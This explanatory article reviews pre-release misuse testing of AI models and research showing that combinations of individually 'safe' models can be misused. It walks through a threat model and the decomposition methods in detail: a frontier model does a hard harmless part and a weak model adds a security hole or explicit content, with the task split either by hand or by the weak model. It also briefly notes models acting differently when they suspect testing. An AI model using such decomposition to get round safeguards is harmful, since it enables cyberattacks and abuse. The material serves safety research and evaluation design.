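# Why testing AI models one at a time can miss misuse risks from combinations of models

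## What pre-release misuse testing checks

Companies that develop large AI models test them for misuse before release. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks, making a chemical weapon or running a covert propaganda campaign. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. The tests usually examine one model at a time, but an adversary can use several models from several companies on the same job. Since 2024, researchers have been studying what single-model tests miss and what developers could test instead.

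Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, worry people most. Developers usually release them with safeguards such as filters, monitoring, rules about who gets access, and training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Before release, a developer has to find out whether the model could do something dangerous and, if so, whether the safeguards would stop it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these two questions in separate parts.

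### Capability tests

A capability test measures whether a model can carry out all or part of a dangerous task when unrestricted, so developers often run these tests with the safeguards off. In cybersecurity, the test can closely resemble the real task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a benchmark that counts how many of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities a model finds again. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%.

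Biological misuse is harder to test because a direct test would involve making a weapon, so developers use substitute tasks. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers knowledge questions about bioweapons, long virology tasks, probing by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes some newer designs. For one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. In another, the firm Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then plan how to check its own work.

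Developers still have to judge whether a model's test scores count as a pass. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work through research scenarios with the model's help, and the blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants stated that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons. The blogger agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have changed it, which seems a fair complaint.

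### Safeguard tests and red-teaming

In a safeguard test, the tester sends harmful requests and counts how often the safeguards stop them. The model may refuse, as its developer trained it to, or a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers, may block the exchange. Claude Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. When one of them blocks an exchange, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security.

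Testers also count the opposite mistake, blocking something harmless. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. Developers care about this number because programmers and biologists are paying customers. A full answer to a harmless question therefore counts as a success in these tests, however difficult the question is.

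Outside groups sometimes run both kinds of test on the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of an OpenAI model in several configurations. One had no biological safeguards, another had the classifiers off but kept the model's refusal training, and others had the full protections that customers would get. SecureBio found mixed changes in capability from earlier models and no distinct jump. In the configuration with the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, although earlier models had refused under the same condition. SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and the public release followed on 17 November 2026. The fully protected variants had refused the task throughout, so testing only the finished product would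 have missed the problem.

Red-teaming is the search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. Much of this work involves finding jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Gray Swan (2026), a company that red-teams models for AI developers, claims to have a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers and also runs automated attacks. Red-teaming can lead developers to change a model before release. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its two GPT-6.2 models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A clean result means only that these particular attackers found nothing serious in the time they had.

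### One system card in detail

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) is a good example of how a developer combines the parts of pre-release misuse testing. The table lists its main findings on misuse.

| Area | What Anthropic tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Capability | Treated as capable in relation to known types of weapon (a level called CB-1), but not novel ones (CB-2) |
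| Cyberattacks | Capability | Equal to or better than Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every test in the card; no sign of novel offensive capabilities |
| Cyberattacks | Safeguards | About as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1; no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |
| Breaches of the Usage Policy | Responses to single requests and in longer conversations | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on single requests; in longer conversations better on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations |
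| Malicious requests to the model as an agent | Refusals, without the extra safeguards of the live product | Lowest refusal rate of the models in the comparison |
| Covert influence campaigns | Capability, in a simulation | More capable than Claude Opus 5, slightly less than Claude Mythos 5.1 |

For the influence campaign tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had reduced safety training, because refusals would otherwise have hidden what the model could do.

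Anthropic released Opus 5.5 despite mixed findings, for reasons that differed by risk. For novel weapons, it relied on the model's limited ability to stand in for scarce human experts, since Opus 5.5 had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. For known weapons, it relied on the same expanded biological safeguards it gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For cyberattacks, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on its classifiers' false alarms.

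The conclusion is therefore that Opus 5.5, with these safeguards, is fit to release. The other models in these findings are included for comparison, and the results describe what Opus 5.5 does by itself. This is a sensible way to assess a product, but it does not show what the product adds for someone who already has access to other models.

### Unable or unwilling

A model can pass a misuse test because it can't do the harmful task, or because refusal training or a filter stops it from doing a task it is capable of. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on novel weapons because it lacked the ability, and on known weapons because of its safeguards.

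Both kinds of pass appear in an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They asked eight models to write programs that worked but contained a deliberate security hole, over 300 examples. When each model got the whole task in one request, all three versions of Claude 3, the frontier models in the test, succeeded 0% of the time. Two small models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, also scored 0%. The frontier models nearly always refused, while most of the weaker models nearly always answered and, when they failed, did so for lack of skill.

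Two other weak models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, did not fit this division cleanly. They completed the task about a quarter of the time, so they would not have passed in either way. All eight models are now old, so the evidence here for the weak-model side of the pattern comes from models released in 2024 or earlier.

Recent evidence shows frontier developers relying more and more on safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that activates additional safeguards. It did the same for GPT-5 as a precaution, acknowledging in the *GPT-5 System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later, in the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI still cited both limited capability and safeguards on cybersecurity. It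 reported that the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks, yet it rated them High and added safeguards.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could largely no longer argue that a model was safe to release because it lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it. Before the launch, the company had said it would rely on training for more reliable refusals, monitoring that can stop suspect activity, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

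Anthropic's current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are a simpler example. They are one underlying model with the same abilities, and only their safeguards differ. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards let it offer Fable to everybody, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Neither a pass based on refusal nor one based on inability is permanent. SecureBio's finding shows that refusals can weaken from one model to the next without the developer intending it. A test can establish inability only if it brings out everything the model can do, which has become harder to guarantee. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic accepts this makes their behaviour in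 real use harder to predict.

### Open-weight models

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its frontier models on its own servers, and customers send requests to them. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, the numbers that training has produced and that make up the model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The download doesn't include the developer's filters and monitoring, but it does include refusal training, which is part of the weights. Users can remove that refusal training by training the model further, or they can download a model that someone else has already altered. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used publicly available versions of four open-weight models that other people had altered so that they never refuse, in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. Passing a misuse test by refusing therefore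 gives no lasting assurance that an open-weight model is safe. Passing because the model is unable to do the harmful task does give some assurance, but only until someone finds a way to make up for what the model lacks.

### From each model to all of them

Jones and colleagues dispute the reassuring view that these practices together suggest. In that view, only frontier models are capable enough for complex malicious tasks, and developers train those models to refuse. Weaker models refuse less, or not at all, but they cannot do much damage, so every model passes.

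Developers who rely on pre-release misuse testing seldom state the assumption behind it, which is that if an adversary cannot get a harmful result from any one released model alone, they cannot get it by using all the released models together. Capability tests, safeguard tests and red-teaming help establish that each model is safe on its own, and developers can strengthen that case with better tests and stronger safeguards. None of this work shows that the models are safe in combination. Jones and colleagues reject the assumption because an adversary can pass one model's output to another.

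## Why a set of safe models need not be safe

Jones and colleagues use a threat model, a description of an attacker's goals and resources, to explain how this works. They published it in 2024 and revised it for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

### The threat model

The adversary has access to a set of models, M. Each model m in the set turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). The adversary wants a particular harmful output, such as a working program with a deliberate security hole. A test r gives r(o) = 1 if the output is what the adversary wants and r(o) = 0 if it isn't.

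The adversary works in turns. Before turn n, they have a transcript, τ, of which model they used in each earlier turn, what they sent it and what it returned. They then choose the next prompt and model, which Jones and colleagues write as a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ). The adversary wins if the new output passes the test. Otherwise they try again, and they fail after N unsuccessful turns.

Suppose M contains a frontier model and a weak model, meaning a less capable model that complies with harmful requests. On turn 1 the adversary has the frontier model write an ordinary, secure program, so r(o₁) = 0. On turn 2 they give the program to the weak model and tell it to add the security hole. If the result runs and contains the hole, r(o₂) = 1 and the adversary has won in two turns, even though the frontier model produced nothing harmful.

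If M contains only one model, or several copies of one model, the adversary can choose only the prompt. The threat model then reduces to ordinary misuse testing, where the tester tries to get a harmful output from one model within N attempts. The adversary can still split the task, and earlier researchers had argued that harmless answers from a single model can add up to a harmful whole. But every part goes to a model with the same abilities and refusals. A second model helps only if it is good at something the first is bad at, or willing to do something the first refuses. Jones and colleagues focus on skill and willingness, but note that models could also differ in their tools, their specialisms or the information they can access.

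Adding a model to M never makes the adversary worse off, because they can ignore it. A safe set of models may therefore become unsafe when any company releases another one, even if the existing models stay the same.

### What "safe" means here

In the 2025 version, Jones and colleagues added a definition under which a model is safe with respect to a malicious task if it fails to accomplish the task on its own. They chose this definition because it matches how developers test models. Real models succeed some percentage of the time, so applying the definition also requires a cut-off success rate.

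Jones and colleagues considered and rejected another definition, under which a model is safe if it always refuses to produce malicious outputs. This is too strict, since it would count a spell-checker as unsafe for correcting a harmful text. It is also too loose, since it would count a new frontier model with perfect refusals as safe even if combining it with today's open-weight models made unprecedented harm possible. The first objection carries less weight, because nobody proposes to test spell-checkers for misuse. The second is serious, and it leads them to suggest treating safety as a property of the whole ecosystem of models.

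### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a harmful task has two parts, one hard but harmless and one easy but harmful. The frontier model completes the hard part with probability 0.90 and the harmful part with probability 0.02, because it nearly always refuses. The weak model completes the hard part with probability 0.05, because it lacks the skill, and the harmful part with probability 0.90.

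| Who does the work | Hard part | Harmful part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model alone | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.8% |
| Weak model alone | 0.05 | 0.90 | 4.5% |
| Frontier model does the hard part, weak model the harmful part | 0.90 | 0.90 | 81% |

With a cut-off of 5%, both models pass. Together they succeed 81% of the time, 18 times as often as the better model alone.

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, which is correct only if the two parts are independent, meaning that success on one makes success on the other neither more nor less likely. This assumption is probably false for real tasks, since a task with an unusually difficult first part may well have a difficult second part too, but it has little effect on the conclusion in this example. Each model in the combination fails at its part 10% of the time. If the two failures never fall on the same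 task, the combination fails 20% of the time, and if they always do, it fails 10% of the time. The combination therefore succeeds between 80% and 90% of the time. A model working alone can't finish the whole task more often than it finishes its worse part, so the frontier model succeeds at most 2% of the time and the weak model at most 5%.

A more important simplification is that the weak model can use whatever the frontier model gives it. In practice, the weak model has to alter something it probably could not have written, and may break it in the process. Sometimes the frontier model's answer is too long for the weak model to take in, which is why Jones and colleagues left the Llama 2 models out of their hacking experiment.

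An unreliable handover lowers the combined success rate to 0.90 × h × 0.90, where h is the probability that the handover works. If h is 0.8, the adversary succeeds about 65% of the time, and if h is 0.5, about 41%. The combination stops outperforming the weak model alone only when h falls to about 0.056, where about 17 in 18 handovers fail.

The result depends much more on the kind of task. Suppose the harmful part is also hard, so that the weak model completes it with probability 0.05 instead of 0.90. The combination then succeeds only 4.5% of the time, because the strong model refuses the harmful part and the weak model usually fails at it. Jones and colleagues claim that many malicious tasks consist of hard, harmless parts and easy, harmful ones. That may be right, but only experiments on actual tasks can support it.

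### The same point as a proof

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes the argument without probabilities. It represents an AI system as a set of capabilities, with rules for which capabilities unlock others. In its smallest example, the only rule is that capabilities u₁ and u₂ together unlock a forbidden capability, f. An agent with only u₁ and an agent with only u₂ are each safe, but if they pool their capabilities, they reach f. In the worked example, u₁ would be the skill to do the hard part and u₂ the willingness to do the harmful part.

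Combining two safe agents can be unsafe only if some capabilities must be held together to unlock another. Spera looked for this kind of dependency in 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, and found it in 42.6% of them. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is at most a hint that harmful tasks often have the same structure.

Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe. A tester who could show that a whole collection was safe would therefore also have shown that each member was safe, but the reverse does not hold.

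Spera does not claim that the mathematics is new and acknowledges that security researchers have studied similar problems for decades. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, and therefore has a commercial interest in them. That interest matters little for the three-capability proof, because anyone can check it in a minute.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion about agents, which they define as language models connected to a computer that runs programs for them. They state that agents that are provably safe individually can still behave unsafely in a group. They also show that, if memory and running time are unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether even a single agent will run a dangerous program.

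Both papers show that, in principle, a set of models can be unsafe even when each model in it is safe. They do not show how often this happens with real models.

### Why the adversary needs a limit

Someone who could do the whole harmful task without help doesn't need a model. They could still write the harmful output themselves, paste it into any model and tell the model to repeat it. The output would pass the test r, so under the formal threat model this would count as misuse of that model, even though the model had contributed nothing. Such an adversary would do no better with several models than with one.

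To avoid this, Jones and colleagues require the adversary to be "bounded", meaning limited in some way in what they can do themselves. They give two cases:

- **Automation.** The misuse has to run without a person's attention, so the adversary must settle on one strategy in advance. Somebody who could write one manipulative message by hand can't write a different one for each of 100,000 people.
- **Superhuman models.** The models can produce things that no human adversary could produce alone.

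Jones and colleagues mainly study automation, though they think some of their tasks would be hard for most people. The superhuman case was largely a future concern in 2024, but it is less remote in cybersecurity now that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level.

Both cases describe real limits, but they leave out some people who matter. Developers who test for biological misuse worry a lot about novices. A novice who wants to make one weapon isn't automating anything, and a model can know far more than a novice without being superhuman. Time is also a limit. People who could not have finished Anthropic's bacteriophage scenario in 16 hours without the model might still have finished it in a month.

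A better condition is that this particular adversary can't produce this output with the time and skill they have. Jones and colleagues come close to it in their introduction, where the adversary wants an output that they could not produce themselves. This condition covers novices as well as the cases of automation and superhuman models.

Many adversaries can also do part of the task themselves. For example, a programmer who can add a security hole to a finished program, but couldn't write the program, can get the program from the frontier model and add the hole without a weak model. The weak model therefore adds little for a person with the right skills and some patience, but much more for a novice or someone who wants thousands of outputs.

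The threat model assumes that the adversary can apply the test r whenever they like, which is too generous. A person who can't do a task often can't tell whether somebody else has done it properly. Without help from a language model, some members of the research team had trouble judging whether the code in their own experiment was correct. An adversary can at least test a hacking script by running it, but checking a chemical or biological weapon is slow and dangerous, and the attempt may attract attention. For such tasks, the threat model probably overstates how easily an adversary could work through N rounds of trial and error.

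### How this differs from a jailbreak

The combined attacks that Jones and colleagues study can succeed even when every safeguard works as designed, whereas a jailbreak requires a safeguard to fail. The frontier model gets a harmless request and answers it well, just as it would for any other customer.

Because of this difference, improving a model's refusals may not prevent misuse of the combination. Suppose the developer in the worked example improves the frontier model's refusals until it never completes the harmful part, so its success rate on that part falls from 0.02 to 0. The frontier model's success rate alone on the whole task then falls from 1.8% to zero. The combination still succeeds 81% of the time, because the adversary never sends the harmful part to the frontier model. To lower the combination's success rate, the developer would have to make the frontier model worse at the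 hard part or stop it from answering, but honest customers want help with the hard part too. Jones and colleagues point out that even a model that could only explain things well might help an adversary, by turning complicated material into something a weak model can use. The same model could help a programmer find and fix a bug.

One weakness of the experiments is that Jones and colleagues made only weak attempts to jailbreak the frontier models. They concede that stronger jailbreaks might succeed more often than combinations on some tasks. In the worked example, if a jailbreak raised the frontier model's chance of completing the harmful part from 0.02 to 0.95, that model alone would succeed 85.5% of the time. That is slightly more often than the combination, and it avoids the risk of errors in passing work between models.

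They reply that this is largely irrelevant. Their experiments show that an adversary of fixed strength can do more with a combination than with one model, and human adversaries have fixed strength too. Even if developers make jailbreaks very difficult or impossible, people may still be able to misuse combinations.

The reply is convincing about future risk because it shows that better refusals can't solve the problem alone, however good they become. It is weaker on present risk. An adversary with limited time could spend it on finding a jailbreak or building a combination, and the experiments don't compare the two at equal effort. Where a good jailbreak is easy to find, the adversary hardly needs a second model, so "largely irrelevant" goes too far. Combinations matter most where safeguards are strong. If results like Anthropic's jailbreak tests of Claude Opus 5.5 hold up in real use, adversaries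 will have more reason to try combinations.

### Two baselines

In a combined attack, the adversary both splits the task and brings in a second model. If the success rate rises, either change could be the reason, because a model may do better on small steps than on one large request even without a second model.

Jones and colleagues use two baselines to separate the effect of splitting a task from the effect of adding a second model. The single-shot baseline gives one model the whole harmful task in one request. The single-model decomposition baseline splits the task as it would be split for a combination, but gives every part to the same model. The difference between the two baselines is the effect of splitting, and the difference between the single-model decomposition baseline and the combined attack is the effect of adding the second model.

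Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weak model succeeds 40% of the time in a single shot, 60% when the adversary splits the task, and 65% when a frontier model does the hard part. The frontier model adds only 5 percentage points, because splitting the task already adds 20. A tester who compared only the 40% and the 65% would credit the frontier model with all 25. The experiment on manipulative tweets had a similar result for tweets aimed at one simulated user. Splitting can also lower the success rate, as it did for both Mistral models on vulnerable code, so a careful tester compares the combination with the single-shot or the split-task baseline, whichever is higher.

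Weak models sometimes refuse too, which makes the baselines harder to interpret. On the vulnerable-code task, Llama 2 70B refused 46% of the time in a single shot but only 3% of the time when it did both halves of the split task. Its success rate barely changed, because it still lacked the skill to do the task without a frontier model.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion about a safeguarded model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures misuse uplift, the success rate with a safeguarded model's help minus the rate without it. To get the rate without help, it asks the weak model the questions directly, which is effectively a single-shot baseline. On a set of biology questions, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B scored almost the same with help from GPT-5 (0.71 and 0.73), but the uplift was 0.37 for Llama and zero for Qwen3.

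The gap comes from the direct questions. Llama refused many of them and scored only 0.34, while Qwen3 scored 0.73. Llama may have been able to answer many of the questions it refused, in which case GPT-5 contributed less than the uplift suggests. Testers could help settle this with a single-model decomposition baseline, in which they have Llama answer the harmless sub-questions itself and compare its score with 0.71.

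## Splitting a task by hand

In two of the four experiments that Jones and colleagues ran in April and May 2024, a person decided in advance how to split the task and used the same split for every example. They call this manual decomposition. In the other two experiments, on hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, a model chose the subtasks.

With models this old, the percentages are not estimates for current ones, but the comparison between one model and two is still informative.

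### Programs with a deliberate security hole

The adversary in the first experiment might contribute the flawed program to an open-source project, wait for other people to install it, and then use the flaw to attack them.

Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions for the test, at the level of an advanced class. For each question, it listed three security mistakes to avoid, which gave 300 examples. One question involves writing a script that lets users upload pictures and PDFs to a folder on a server, and one of the three mistakes listed for it would let a user put files outside that folder.

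The frontier models were Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in descending order of capability. The weak models were three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. In the combined attack, the frontier model wrote an ordinary program and the weak model added the hole. Jones and colleagues tested all 15 pairs and ran both baselines for every model. An output counted as a success only if OpenAI's GPT-4 judged that the program did its job as written and contained the hole in an exploitable form.

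| Model | Whole task in one request | Split task, same model | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 0% | 0% | – |

In their summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues write that combinations outperform individual models "sometimes by a factor of ten". That is true of Llama 2 70B, whose success rate rose 13-fold over its better baseline. Mistral 7B's rate only doubled, and Mixtral's rose by about a quarter. Mixtral did slightly worse with Claude 3 Haiku (24.3%) than alone.

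Mixtral's gain of 6 percentage points with Opus may be partly luck, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points if the two results are independent. The uncertainty could be larger, since the published margins of error appear to have been calculated as if the 300 examples were independent, although every three share a programming question.

### Refusal or lack of skill

Splitting the task did little to help without a second model. Llama 2 70B gained 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error, while Mistral 7B lost 7 points and Mixtral lost 9. The large gain for Llama 2 70B therefore came from having Claude's program to work on.

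The three frontier models failed because they refused. Even Haiku, the least strict of them, refused at least 92% of the time. The two Mistral models and Llama 2 70B failed mostly because they weren't capable enough.

Llama 2 13B doesn't fit this pattern. It refused 97% of the time when given the whole task in one request and 89% of the time when the task was split, so its score of zero is weak evidence that it lacked the skill. Even with a Claude program to edit, it refused about 84% of the time and succeeded at most 4% of the time. The smaller Llama 2 7B refused less and succeeded more often, 8% to 11% of the time. But counting only the examples each model answered, the 13B model did better with Opus, succeeding on about 25% compared with about 18% for the 7B model. An adversary who removed the 13B model's refusal training might therefore do much better than 4%.

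Jones and colleagues used a crude measure of refusal. They counted any output that didn't begin like a Python script as a refusal, so a model that made a friendly remark before giving the code would have counted as refusing.

### Which pairs were safe to begin with

The paper's title refers to combinations of safe models, but Mistral 7B and Mixtral were not safe by the paper's definition, since they succeeded about a quarter of the time on their own.

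With a cut-off of 5%, as in the worked example, the 15 pairs divide as follows:

- In six pairs, both models pass alone and the combination fails. These are the pairs with Llama 2 70B and Llama 2 7B.
- In three pairs, both models pass alone and so does the combination. These are the pairs with Llama 2 13B.
- In six pairs, the weak model has already failed alone. These are the pairs with Mistral 7B and Mixtral.

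Only the first six pairs show safe models becoming unsafe together, as the title claims. The pairs with Mistral 7B support a different claim, that a frontier model which refuses everything harmful can still make an unsafe model about twice as effective. That also matters to a developer deciding whether to release the frontier model.

### Do better models make it worse?

Jones and colleagues conclude from the code experiment that the risk will grow as stronger models replace the ones they tested. Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models, and the fifth, Llama 2 7B, did about as well with Haiku as with Opus.

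However, the trend among the frontier models is weak, and Haiku, the smallest Claude model, already provided most of the benefit. Replacing Haiku with Opus added only about 4 to 8 points for Llama 2 70B and the two Mistral models. Three of the five weak models did slightly worse with Sonnet than with Haiku, even though Sonnet is more capable.

The choice of weak model made a much larger difference. With Opus, the success rate rose from 4% for Llama 2 13B to 43% for Llama 2 70B, although the smaller model's refusals explain part of that rise. But Mixtral, the larger of the two Mistral models, did worse than Mistral 7B with every Claude model. The forecast is plausible because a better starting program and a more skilled editor should both help, but three frontier models from one company and five weak models are too few to establish it.

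### Explicit images

In the second experiment, the adversary wanted realistic explicit images of people in particular scenes. Developers often block such images for ethical and reputational reasons. The experiment used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 as the frontier model and Stable Diffusion v1.5, which anyone could download, as the weak one.

Jones and colleagues used three sets of 100 captions, all describing adults. The first covered everyday activities, the second unrealistic situations such as eating lunch in space, and the third yoga on a beach, chosen for its unusual poses. DALL-E 3 made a harmless picture of each scene, and a version of Stable Diffusion built for editing made it explicit. They counted an image as a success if it was high quality, showed the right activity and included nudity.

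| Captions | Stable Diffusion, one request | Stable Diffusion, split task | DALL-E 3, one request | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities | 1% | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Unrealistic settings | 2% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Yoga on a beach | 0% | 12% | 1% | 54% |

The combination did better than either model alone on all three sets. Splitting the task made a noticeable difference only for yoga, where it raised Stable Diffusion's success rate from 0% to 12%. Using DALL-E 3 for the first picture added another 42 points. Stable Diffusion's pictures often looked unrealistic or left out part of the caption, while DALL-E 3 could draw the scenes well but refused the explicit versions.

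DALL-E 3 has no split-task baseline because it didn't offer editing at the time. This probably matters little, since DALL-E 3 would have had to make the picture explicit itself, and it had done that for only one of 300 direct requests.

The three combined results are harder to compare with one another because Jones and colleagues worded the harmless requests in two of the sets, unrealistic settings and yoga, to make the later edit easier. The gap between 14% and 54% may therefore reflect the wording as well as the scenes.

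They labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without being told which method had made each one. This was a good precaution, but a labeller could often have guessed the method because DALL-E 3's pictures looked much better than Stable Diffusion's. Judging whether an image is "high quality" is also more subjective than judging activity or nudity, which leave little room for opinion. Even so, a modest bias in judging quality would not explain the difference between 2% and 30%.

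### Questions written by a model

The code experiment relies more on AI models. Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions, listed the holes and, in a third of the pairs, wrote the programs. It may have written questions that it answers unusually well, which would raise the combined success rate.

Jones and colleagues used synthetic questions because they found no existing set for the misuse they wanted to study. They chose Claude to write them because its questions were much harder than those of the other models they tried. They concede that people would have written slightly more varied questions, but argue that Claude's were varied enough because many success rates fell well between 0% and 100%. With too little variety, they argue, the rates would have bunched near 0% or 100%.

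This argument shows that the questions varied in difficulty, but not that they were realistic. Somebody attacking an open-source project would usually have to change a large existing program and get the change past its maintainers. The experiment asked for short, self-contained scripts. The judging instructions also told GPT-4 which vulnerability to look for, so the experiment did not measure whether a reviewer without that information would have noticed anything. The 43% is the rate at which the pair produced a suitable program, and the success rate of a real attack could be much lower.

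### GPT-4 as judge

The code experiment's most serious weakness is its reliance on GPT-4 to judge the outputs. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 because paying security experts to label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. They did not include it among the models they tested because models can favour their own work. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which examines AI models as judges of software, also lists favouritism within a model family as a possible bias, but GPT-4 belongs to a different family from all eight models tested here.

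They argue that a judge's mistakes should affect single models and combinations alike, and that the largest gaps are too big for judging error to explain. They never adjusted the attacks to get better ratings from GPT-4. They add that people judged the images, and combinations did better there too.

A constant error rate in GPT-4's grading can't explain the 42.7%. When Llama 2 70B did both halves of the task, GPT-4 passed only 3.3% of its outputs, so it can't have been passing many of that model's bad programs. For errors alone to produce the 42.7%, GPT-4 would have to pass bad programs more than ten times as often when Claude had written the first draft.

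That is somewhat plausible, because the two sets of failures may look very different. A program that Llama 2 70B wrote by itself may fail in obvious ways, while a Claude program that Llama has edited may look professional even if it doesn't work or lacks the vulnerability.

Similar judges have missed such failures at different rates in different tests. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, passed 85% of correct Python programs but also 37% of incorrect ones. Adding a comment that declared the code correct raised the share of incorrect programs it passed to 49%. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, got better results from GPT-4, which was about 80% accurate on a mixture of correct and subtly wrong programs and didn't lean towards calling them correct. They also found that wrong programs from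 stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones. This is evidence against a bias towards polished code, but none of the programs came from a frontier model.

Judging whether a program has a security hole is a separate task with errors of its own. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), a model judge agreed with manual inspection 77% to 81% of the time.

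A rough calculation shows how much these errors could matter. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of good outputs that the judge passes and f the share of bad outputs that it passes. The measured rate is then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the judge makes errors at the rates Moon and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, a measured rate of 42.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 12%. If the judge is instead right 80% of the time on both good and bad outputs, close to what Gu and colleagues found, the true rate would be about 38%. Llama 2 70B's true rate on the split task would be at most about 4% in either case. These figures are only illustrative, because they come from different programs and treat GPT-4's two answers as one.

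On these assumptions, the combination still does better than Llama 2 70B alone, but the defence doesn't hold for the size of the improvement. It could be a factor of three, or it could be nine or more. For Mixtral, which gained only 6 points, judging error could account for the whole difference.

Jones and colleagues also don't report a simple control, which is how often Claude's programs contained the hole before the weak model edited them. Models often write insecure code by accident. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes a benchmark called BaxBench that has models write the server side of web applications and then attacks the applications that work. The attacks succeed against around half of them.

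If some of Claude's programs already had the vulnerability, the weak model only had to return them unchanged, and the 0% for Claude 3 Opus alone understates what an adversary could get from it with an innocent request. Mistral 7B reached 50% and Mixtral 31% when editing Opus's programs, so the weak model's contribution clearly mattered, but that difference does not show how many programs were vulnerable from the start. Counting them would have required GPT-4 to judge the unedited programs from the three Claude models against the 300 examples, adding 900 verdicts to the 12,000.

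## Letting a weak model do the splitting

Manual decomposition needs a person who can separate the hard part of a task from the harmful part. That is easy when the plan is to add a security hole to a finished program, but many tasks have no obvious dividing line. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model propose the subtasks, a method they call automated decomposition. They tried it on hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

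### Three stages

The adversary makes five requests in three stages:

1. The weak model reads the harmful task and proposes three harmless tasks related to it.
2. The frontier model solves the three harmless tasks, one request each.
3. The weak model gets the harmful task again, this time with the three harmless tasks and their solutions as examples, and attempts all of it.

In a harmless example, a small model can't write a program to produce a company's invoices. It might propose programs that print receipts, add up a month's orders and fill in a form letter. A stronger model writes all three, and the small model then writes the invoice program with those programs in its prompt. They help by showing how a competent programmer handles similar problems, though nobody could make the invoice program by joining them together.

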